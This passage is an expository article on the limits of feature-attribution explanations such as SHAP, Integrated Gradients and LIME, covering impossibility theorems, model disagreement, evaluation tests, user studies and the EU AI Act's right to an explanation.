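People often treat an attribution as evidence of what a model would do in other circumstances. A loan applicant who sees a positive score for savings may conclude that she should save more, and a hospital that sees a score of zero for a watermark may conclude that its X-ray model ignores watermarks. In one published case that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, researchers took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria for cancer trials had no effect on the survival results. Even correctly computed scores do not necessarily support such conclusions.

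### Guessing from a score

Bilodeau and colleagues treat using an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user has two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises with savings near the applicant's current amount, or that it falls. The user sees the attribution and then picks one hypothesis by any rule, including a randomized one.

Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the rule is. Specificity is the chance that the rule picks the first hypothesis when the first is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it picks the second when the second is true, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. A coin flip gets 0.5 for both, and a rule that always picks the second hypothesis has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for every rule that ignores the attribution, so the attribution helps only if some rule that uses it gets a higher total.

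The main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X)], where E[f(X)] is the average output over one or more baseline inputs.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients and the usual, marginal version of SHAP have both properties. If a model uses only one feature, any such method must give that feature a score of f(x) − E[f(X)].

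Suppose three models score applicants on savings alone, in thousands of euros. The table gives their outputs at four amounts, and each model's output is linear between neighbouring amounts.

| Savings | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model C | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

For an applicant with savings of 5 and a baseline of no savings, the score for savings is 2 − 0 = 2 under both A and B, even though saving a little more would help her under A and hurt her under B. Model C matches A for savings of 4 or more, but its score for savings is 2 − 5 = −3.

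The proof generalises this example. For any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both, because changing the model far from the input changes its average output over the baseline, and so its score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore have the same score. A rule that uses only the score must return "falling" with the same probability r for both, so its sensitivity is at most r and its specificity is at most 1 − r. Their sum can't exceed 1.

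The theorem assumes that the baseline includes something outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, such as a black image or a single distant training example. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can represent any such function. Linear models are not rich enough, and most methods describe them correctly.

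Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues, this result places the failure in the very neighbourhood that the user asked about.

A gradient would distinguish A from B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient determines whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the neighbourhood is small enough, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the neighbourhood is. But how small it must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient at one point.

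The theorem is about the worst model in the set, but scores can also mislead on average. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, Bilodeau and colleagues show that with suitable baselines the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline's values average 0 and their squares average 0.6, the score is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30% of the time.

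Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds. Average test accuracy was between 80% and 100% on the seven classification datasets. They then varied one feature at a time in 20 test examples, by up to 10% of the feature's range in each direction. They used the resulting outputs to establish whether raising or lowering the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

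SHAP and Integrated Gradients predicted the answers about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds noise did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. The image result matters less, because each feature was a single pixel and few users want to know what one pixel does. The results are curves without summary scores, so the gaps between methods are hard to quantify.

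The experiments tested SHAP's shares of credit as a guide to the effects of small changes. People often use the shares this way, although that isn't their purpose, so the results don't show that SHAP computes them incorrectly.

The alternative is to run the model on the changed input. One run can show an applicant what would happen with savings of 6, but ruling out an effect for every possible small change takes many more. If the model's steepness has a known limit, a large change in output at one point means that nearby points also show some change, so enough random samples will find it. Bilodeau and colleagues use the example of ten pixels containing a watermark. With a slope limit of 1, if a 5% change in those pixels can move the output by more than 1%, about 20,000 runs would have a better than 90% chance of detecting it, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with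 the number of features that vary together, so this won't work for whole photographs.

### What an explanation rules out

SHAP fails this test partly because it depends on a distant baseline, but a second set of theorems shows that purely local methods aren't safe either. The theorems come from *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), which has also appeared under the title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

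Günther and colleagues start from the set of models that the user considers possible, such as all decision trees or all differentiable functions. Learning the output for one input rules out the models that give a different output there. Learning the explanation of that output then rules out the remaining models that have a different explanation. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex.

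Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) interprets as how well a set of functions can fit random labels. To calculate it, we draw n random inputs and label each one +1 or −1 by a coin flip. We score each model in the set by multiplying its output on each input by that input's label and averaging the products, and we keep the highest score. The complexity is the average of this highest score over many draws of inputs and labels.

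If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of models that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1. A single model has a complexity of 0, because random labels disagree with its outputs as often as they agree. A set of two models, one that always outputs 1 and one that always outputs −1, has a complexity of 0.5 on two inputs. If the two random labels are the same, one model matches both and scores 1, and if they differ, each model matches only one and scores 0. These cases are equally likely, so the average best score is 0.5. An explanation that ruled out one of the models would reduce the complexity to 0.

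Under this definition, a faithful explanation can be worthless. For example, an explanation that only repeats the output is perfectly faithful but rules nothing out. An explanation the provider made up without looking at the model also rules nothing out, however plausible it is.

Gradients are highly informative about linear models, since the output and slope at one point determine the whole model. They are uninformative about the set of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. We can bend the function that best fits some random labels in a tiny region around the explained input until its slope there matches the explanation. The region can be small enough to contain none of the random inputs, so the function still fits the labels as well as before. Gradients are also uninformative about functions that stay within a small distance of a straight line, because tiny ripples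 can produce any slope.

SHAP uses the model's outputs over a much larger part of the input space, but Günther and colleagues prove that it's uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth. An input's SHAP scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with that input. If the features are continuous, a randomly drawn input has no chance of sharing a value exactly. A deep enough tree can fit each random input in a leaf small enough to exclude the inputs that affect the scores, and use its other leaves to produce any required scores.

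Even for models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, a local explanation doesn't show how the model treats nearby inputs. SHAP works best on these models because it recovers exactly how much each feature's tree adds compared with that tree's average. An applicant would get the correct SHAP value for her exact income, but someone who earned one cent more could get a completely different one.

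Restricting the set of models reverses these results. For gradients, the restriction must limit how fast the slope changes, say to at most β per unit of distance, and not just how steep it is, because a limited slope can still change abruptly. The output at distance r then differs from the straight-line prediction by at most βr²/2. With a slope of 3 and β = 2, moving by 0.1 changes the output by 0.3, give or take 0.01. With β = 2,000, the margin would be 10, far larger than the predicted change, but the explanation would still count as informative under the definition used by Günther and colleagues, who acknowledge that it doesn't measure how much information an explanation carries.

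SHAP is informative if the trees have maximum depth K and therefore at most 2^K leaves. The scores add up to the output minus the average output, so together with the output they reveal the average. A tree that needs all its leaves to fit the random labels can't always match that average too.

The other way to make an explanation informative is to certify it over a region. A gradient is informative about functions of limited slope if it is guaranteed to change only slowly within a stated distance. An anchor is a rule such as "income above 4 and repayments below 1". If every applicant who satisfies the rule gets the same decision, the anchor is informative even about trees of unlimited depth. If only 99% of them do, it is not informative about such trees, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the region.

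A counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that would have led to a different decision. If it is provably the nearest such input, every closer input must get the original decision. Practical software usually searches for any nearby input with a different decision, which gives no such guarantee.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a loan application. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34 with $14,000. The explanation was correct, but it didn't cover an applicant two years older, or even a 32-year-old with $15,000.

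Their remedy is a card that states the region in which the advice holds. Their example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises a refused applicant to increase her savings to 100 marks. It adds that any higher amount will also work as long as she doesn't open a checking account, but that a new job or another dependant could change the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a checklist for reporting an attribution's baseline and other assumptions alongside the scores. These details would clarify what a score means, but they wouldn't guarantee anything about nearby inputs.

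### Equally accurate models that disagree

A lender that retrains its model can get different explanations for the same people, even if the new model is just as accurate. This can happen when two inputs carry nearly the same information, because one model may rely on the first and another on the second. It is an example of the Rashomon effect.

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal and have a mean of 0. Model A outputs 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and model B outputs 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂, so they agree on every real case. For the input (1, 1), marginal SHAP gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0.9 and 0.1 under A, and 0.1 and 0.9 under B. Two models can also have nearly the same outputs but different scores when the inputs are only highly correlated. Suppose each input has a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.98 and the best model is their plain average. A and B then each add a mean squared error of 0.0064,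 on an output with a variance of 0.99.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features by importance can have all of these properties when equally good models disagree in this way:

- Faithful: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
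- Complete: it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of SHAP scores.)

The proof is short. A complete ranking has to put either x₁ or x₂ first. If the ranking is stable, it puts the same one first for both models, so it is unfaithful to either A or B. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof by computer.

The theorem applies only if training can produce models that disagree. If x₁ and x₂ are interchangeable in the data, swapping their roles in any model gives an equally accurate model with their scores swapped. If training involves chance and favors neither, each order of the scores is equally likely.

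Two highly correlated features can keep a stable order in an explanation if one contributes much more than the other. In a dataset of 32,581 Lending Club loans, the borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much.

Retraining can reverse the importance ranking of two correlated, similarly important features almost half the time. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on a breast cancer dataset, changing the random seed and the split between training and test data each time. The ranking of two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, where the maximum is 50%. Of all 435 pairs of features, 37% had a flip rate above 10%. That share fell to 23% when the researchers kept the data split fixed, so part of the instability came from changing the split.

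Across 20 neural networks, 87% of pairs had a flip rate above 10%. SHAP relies on random sampling here, which could have reversed some rankings, so the researchers also ran it 20 times on a single network. Only 11% of pairs had a flip rate above 10% in that test, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks. In a wider survey using tree-based models, 52 of 77 public datasets (68%) had at least one correlated pair with a flip rate above 10%.

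These rankings use scores averaged over many inputs, but the proof also holds for one person's scores. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender whose data included five correlated types of income, such as salary and bonus. They trained 25 models, and for 43.2% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the lender used.

A lender that must disclose its actual reasons can still do so, because only one of those models made the decision. But those reasons may depend partly on chance in training, so a retrained model might not refuse the same applicant on the same grounds.

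Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the SHAP scores of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties between features that the average can't separate. Averaging makes the ranking more stable, but the ranking then describes what the training procedure tends to produce rather than the model that refused the applicant. A stable ranking can also take many models. For the two size measurements, averaging 25 reduced the flip rate only from 45% to 30%. The rate was zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models to average.

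Conditional SHAP avoids the disagreement between A and B by giving x₁ and x₂ equal scores in both models, but those scores don't show that A hardly uses x₂.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The first two sets of theorems are about the worst models in very large sets, and training may never produce such models. The theorem on SHAP and Integrated Gradients shows that networks with misleading scores exist, but not that training produces them.

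Experiments on trained networks partly show whether this theorem's worst case arises in practice. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as badly as the theorem allows, even on networks produced by ordinary training. These were small networks on standard datasets, so the results may not carry over to every application. Gradients also succeeded on some tabular datasets, which shows that trained models can be simpler than the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that this simplicity explains the success, but they point out that users can't know in advance whether a method will work for their task.

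The objection is stronger against the results on informativeness. In those results, the set of possible models represents what the user knows, and a user who knows that a network was trained by standard methods on real data knows more than that it's differentiable. If such training reliably produced functions with low curvature, gradients would be informative after all.

Ordinary image networks don't seem to have low curvature, since Smilkov and colleagues found that their slopes fluctuate sharply. Günther and colleagues note that other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature, so developers can achieve this if they aim for it. Günther and colleagues still consider current local explanations unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable.

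This objection applies least to the results on retraining, because the disagreements appeared between models produced by ordinary training. The main doubt is how common interchangeable features are outside benchmark datasets. A company that removes redundant inputs before training would probably see fewer reversals.

These limits would remain in a network whose functions were perfectly separate, because they appear even in models that are easy to inspect. The savings models have one input and a few straight pieces. A person can follow every step of a decision tree, however deep, and can read the weights 0.9 and 0.1 directly from model A. The scores mislead because they leave out most of a model's behaviour, or because training could just as easily have produced another model.

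## How explanations are tested, and what the tests have found

Researchers have no known correct explanation of a trained network's output to compare against, so they test explanations indirectly. They delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, scramble the network's weights to see whether the explanation changes, or plant a false cue and see whether anyone finds it. These tests have exposed flaws in methods that looked convincing, but they can fail a correct explanation or pass a useless one.

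### Deleting the top-ranked features

If an explanation is right about which features mattered most, deleting them should change the output a lot. DeYoung and colleagues (2020), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of language tasks, measured this with two numbers. Write f for the probability that the model gives its original answer, x for the text and r for the words that the explanation ranks highest:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

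sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a film review is positive, and the explanation's top word is "awesome". Without that word, the model is 40% sure, so comprehensiveness is 0.5. With only that word, it is 85% sure, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues averaged both scores over several cut-offs, because the result depends on how many words count as top-ranked.

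In one comparison, gradients and LIME picked out more comprehensive sets of words than attention weights did. Attention weights agreed better with the words that people had highlighted as reasons, so they were more plausible as explanations but less faithful, as measured by comprehensiveness.

The two numbers can conflict. When there is both smoke and heat, an explanation of the fire alarms might name only smoke. For the alarm that needs both, deleting smoke takes the output from 1 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 1, the best possible value. But smoke alone doesn't trigger the alarm, so sufficiency is also 1, the worst possible value. For the alarm that needs only one, both numbers are 0, which is the worst comprehensiveness and the best sufficiency. Neither number alone would show that the explanation left out heat.

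Deletion tests also share a weakness with the methods they judge, since a text with words deleted is unlike anything in the model's training. If the output drops, the deleted words may have mattered, or the model may handle incomplete text badly. Han and colleagues found that the best method changed with what replaced the deleted words. Some methods, such as occlusion, have a built-in advantage. Occlusion scores features by deleting them, so it will tend to do well when the test deletes features in the same way.

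### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to remove the doubt about unnatural inputs with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester uses an explanation method to rank the pixels in every image in a dataset, replaces the top-ranked pixels with a uniform colour, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy on altered test images. The new network was trained on images with such gaps, so they shouldn't confuse it. If its accuracy still falls, the missing pixels must have carried information that it couldn't get elsewhere. They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, because accuracy varies between training runs.

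They first checked the test on artificial data with known informative features. When they removed the uninformative features first, accuracy stayed level until all of those, 75% of the total, were gone.

After retraining with 90% of the pixels removed at random, a network could still correctly classify more than 60% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, compared with about 77% for intact images. Removing the pixels that gradients, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad in its usual form did no better. Only two variants of SmoothGrad lowered accuracy more than random removal, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes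 their variance.

A later test on CIFAR10, a set of much smaller images, produced a similar split. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that with Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of SHAP for neural networks, accuracy held until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Four other methods did better, including Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse heat map from one of the network's last layers.

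ROAR measures the accuracy of new networks, not of the network that the explanations describe, so its results may be weaker evidence against some popular methods than they seem. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection and concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of how well a method finds a dataset's key features.

Removing inputs and retraining can make a faithful explanation appear worthless. Suppose that two inputs are always equal and a model uses only the first. A faithful explanation ranks the first input at the top, but after the tester removes it and retrains, the new model uses the second input and is just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that with fully redundant features, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. The 60% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels shows that photographs contain a great deal of redundancy.

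ROAR also favours blurry maps. The researchers who ran the CIFAR10 test suspected that Grad-CAM had scored well because its maps are smooth. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its score rose to about the same level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which appeared at a machine learning workshop in 2026, treats this as a persistent bias. It uses the data processing inequality, which implies that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. Blurring a finished map therefore can't make it more informative about the network, but it can improve the map's ROAR score. The same bias affects ROAD, a later test that avoids retraining by filling in the removed pixels less conspicuously.

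This is probably because neighbouring pixels are similar. A retrained network can guess a single missing pixel from the ones around it, but not a whole missing patch. A method that marks scattered pixels will therefore score badly even if the original network did use scattered pixels, which Smilkov and colleagues thought possible.

### Scrambling the network

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether saliency maps do by replacing the network's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that stays the same cannot be describing it.

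In the loan network from the first section, the score is *s* = *m* − 3*h*. If we replace the −3 with 0.5, the slope for the refused applicant's repayments goes from −6 to 1. The gradient explanation changes with the model, so it passes the test.

Adebayo and colleagues tested seven methods on image networks. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the upper layers. Those maps look sharp and follow the outlines of objects, but so does the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks abrupt changes in brightness without a trained model. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge because it multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the object's outline remained visible even after the gradients had become meaningless.

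In another version of the test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the training labels with over 95% accuracy but could only guess the labels of new images. Guided backpropagation again gave similar maps for these networks and for networks trained on the correct labels.

Passing this test means little by itself, because a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would also pass easily, since its maps would always change. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that uninformative maps of roughly this kind do get high scores. It also showed that failing can be misleading, because when only the upper layers are randomized, the strongest activations from the intact lower layers still tend to contribute most to the output, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. *Revisiting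 Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argued that some of the original failures came from the choice of images and tasks. The test is best for rejecting methods whose maps barely respond to the model, and it can't rank the others.

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) applied similar controls to language models. They had set out to use two established techniques to learn how these models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a kind of dog, but both techniques failed the controls to some degree.

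One technique was to read attention weights as relations between words. If part of a model puts a lot of attention on "dog" when processing "Labradoodle", researchers may conclude that it has linked the breed to the category. Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled the vectors that represent the words, added noise to the attention calculation and swapped positions, and the resulting attention maps still looked linguistically structured. They also found that by the middle layers, the vector at each position was very different from the vector of the word that started there, because every layer mixes in information from other positions. Attention between two positions deep in the network is therefore not clearly a link between two words. The paper gives no figures for these attention results, and the only model it names is BERT, from 2018, so the results are a reason for caution about the technique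 but don't show how strong the problem is in current models.

The other technique, property inference, uses lists of properties that people associate with words, such as "has four legs" for "dog". Researchers fit a regression to predict these properties from a model's word vectors. If it succeeds on new words, they conclude that the vectors contain that knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the procedure with shuffled properties and with random noise. They also calculated a ceiling for each score by predicting the list of properties from itself. The table shows their results for three lists. The McRae and Buchanan scores measure how well the ten top-ranked properties match the real ones, and the Binder scores are rank correlations.

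| List | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling for shuffled | Random noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

Shuffled properties have no meaningful connection to the words, so their score of 0.10 must reflect something other than knowledge, such as how common each property is. But real properties scored at least twice as high on every list, so Abdelhalim and colleagues go too far when they describe the two sets of scores as nearly the same. In another control, they replaced the correct categories with random ones, so that a dog might become a kind of furniture. The McRae score fell only to 0.23, but all the other properties stayed intact, so a small drop would be expected even if the vectors do contain the categories.

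A score of 0.25 means little unless it is compared with the score for shuffled data. Researchers now use random baselines in the same way to check sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into parts.

### Planting a false cue

Testers who choose what a model will rely on know roughly what a correct explanation should show. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image models on data in which an irrelevant feature predicted the answer, such as a hospital's tag or stripe on an X-ray, or a blurred background. They then checked whether explanations of the models' outputs revealed that feature.

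Adebayo and colleagues were mainly concerned with users who don't already suspect the false cue. A user who suspects that a model relies on hospital tags can check what the maps highlight in tagged images, but other users will look at ordinary images, most of which may have no tag. The researchers therefore also trained normal models without the false cue and compared their explanations of ordinary images with those of the faulty models. If the explanations look alike, they give the user no reason to suspect the faulty model.

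Researchers tested attribution maps, explanations based on human concepts, and methods that find the most influential training examples. These methods could sometimes confirm a visible cue the user already had in mind, but they were ineffective when the cue was unknown, especially if it was something like background blur. Blur has no obvious location, so even a map that correctly highlights the background doesn't show that sharpness is the problem.

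The attribution maps could also indicate that a normal model relied on the tag in an image when it didn't. A developer who trusted such a map would try to fix a fault that wasn't there.

The COVID-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied are a real case of the same problem. The maps highlighted laterality markers, but a researcher had to know that the markers were irrelevant and swap them between X-rays to establish what the networks were doing.

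Planted cues are cruder than most shortcuts that networks learn by themselves, so a method that finds a bright tag may still miss a subtle difference between scanners. The tester also has to confirm that the model uses the cue, by adding it to ordinary images and checking that the predictions change, because a model trained on a cue may not rely on it alone. Still, this test is the closest to what people want explanations to do, and attribution methods did poorly on it.

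### When methods disagree

Users who can't test an explanation may check whether a second method agrees with it. Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often explanation methods agree. They compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and several based on gradients, on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

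Researchers have used several measures of agreement between explanations, and the choice of measure affects the result. Suppose one method's top three features for a loan refusal are income, debt and age, in that order, and another's are debt, savings and income. The lists share two of their three features, so the feature agreement is 2/3. No feature has the same position in both, so the rank agreement is 0.

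Methods often disagreed by these measures, and tended to disagree more about complex models than about simple ones. For photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of about 0.9 over patches of the image. Gradient methods, which score single pixels, often disagreed with one another. Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists. Most had run into disagreements in their own work and had no principled way to settle them. Some chose the method they knew best, and others chose the explanation that seemed most plausible because it matched their intuition.

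Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they answer different questions, as the fire alarms showed. Agreement isn't very reassuring either, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients agreed on both alarms but didn't distinguish them. This is a practical problem for someone who has been refused a loan, because the lender chooses the method and therefore which reasons are listed.

### What people do with explanations

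The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish huskies from wolves, choosing training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. The classifier had mislabelled two of the ten photographs, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

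Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. LIME's explanations then showed them which patches of each image had led to the prediction. Afterwards only 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

The effect is large, but the conditions were favourable. Snow is easy to see and obviously irrelevant to the species, and almost half of the students had already suspected it. The same students answered before and after seeing the explanations, and there was no comparison group that only spent longer looking at the photographs. The study shows that an explanation can expose a visible fault to trained people who are looking for one.

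*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people do tasks with an AI. Participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. People working with the AI did no better with explanations than when it showed only how confident it was.

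In a randomised study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, *JAMA*, 2023). The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treated hospital patients in 13 US states. Each read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

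For some patients, the clinicians also saw a model's prediction. The researchers had biased some of the models so that, for example, they gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians saw heat maps of the X-ray along with the predictions, and the other half saw only the predictions.

| Condition | Change in diagnostic accuracy (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
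| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 |
| Normal model, heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 |

Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Biased models lowered their accuracy by about 11 points, far more than normal models raised it. Adding heat maps recovered only about 2 of those points, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). The interval is consistent with a modest benefit from heat maps, but not with one large enough to offset most of the loss.

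Two-thirds of the clinicians hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, which may explain part of the result. The form of explanation probably matters too. A heat map marks regions of an X-ray, so a clinician who saw bone or fat highlighted would still have to work out that the model was responding to the patient's age or weight. The students in the husky study, by contrast, only had to recognise snow. The clinicians worked from written cases in an online survey, and with real patients they might take more care or have less time.

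### Reading the explanation as a fact about the world

Researchers also use explanations, often to learn about customers or markets rather than the model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about the data. For example, some papers used SHAP scores to identify which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals and more than half among the rest.

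To see how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets from known formulas, varying the number of features, the strength of the correlations between them, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they trained the most accurate model they could find, explained it, and compared the explanation with the formula on two measures. Direction alignment is the share of cases in which the explanation correctly indicates whether raising a feature raises or lowers the true outcome. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the explanation and their true importance.

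Average alignment was high, and SHAP did better than LIME. But alignment was much lower on some datasets, even though the models predicted well. In the worst cases, LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which is no better than chance. SHAP's strength alignment also fell to about 0.5. Because strength alignment is a rank correlation, 0.5 still means moderate agreement, but a researcher who reported the top feature as the main driver of sales could easily name the wrong one.

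For strength, the true order was computed by applying the same method to the true formula. Any mismatch therefore came from the trained model, which had learned something different from the formula, and a perfectly faithful explanation would have reproduced the model's mistake. The mismatch measures the gap that Oh and Jin describe between explaining the model and explaining the world.

SHAP's direction alignment improves with a model's accuracy but remains imperfect. An increase of 5 percentage points in test accuracy went with an increase of 0.10 in alignment. Wang and colleagues also compared the ten best models for each dataset. These models were all within 3 percentage points of one another in accuracy, but they could still rely on very different features. In one dataset with 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Correlated features worsened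 alignment the most, as one would expect from the proof by Caraker and colleagues.

Differences between the models' explanations can warn that an explanation is unreliable. Wang and colleagues measured how well the feature rankings from the ten models agreed, which a researcher can do without knowing the truth. This agreement correlated with strength alignment at 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions barely correlated with strength alignment, at 0.09 for SHAP and 0.02 for LIME. Agreement between explanations was a weaker guide to whether a feature's direction was right, with correlations of 0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME.

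Averaging the explanations of all ten models somewhat improved SHAP's results on direction, but some bad cases remained. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses with methods designed for the purpose, such as experiments or econometric regression.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation, such as a bank or an employer, bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision (current text in European Commission AI Act Service Desk,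 *Article 86*).

The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on access to education. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The woman in Austria relied on the EU's data protection law, which already gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions. Article 86 would go further by also covering decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output.

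It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The right formally applies already, because the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026 and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended rules on dates, doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. But Article 86 depends on the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and an amending law in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those rules until 2 December 2027.

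Under the same law, if a high-risk system was on the market before the classification rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. On the most natural reading, few people will be able to rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and someone refused a loan on the basis of an older, unchanged system may not be able to rely on it even then.

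Article 86 doesn't name any explanation method or set a standard for accuracy. Technical standards might eventually fill part of the gap, but they are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

A bank can describe the system's role without any explanation method, since it knows whether a score decided the case or only informed a loan officer's decision. The easiest way to describe the main elements of the decision would be to list the features with the highest SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc methods in their current form would be appropriate under Article 86, for the same reasons they consider them unsuitable for audits.

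The experiments support the same conclusion, since a different explanation method could produce a different list of reasons. A bank's explanation would be better supported if the bank reran the model with a different income or less debt and reported the results and the range it tested. This would also be close to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Austrian case.

Even then, the applicant would have to trust the bank. Research surveyed by Popoola and Sheppard (2026) in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* has shown that companies can build models that discriminate but whose explanations look harmless. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot certify that a model treats groups fairly.

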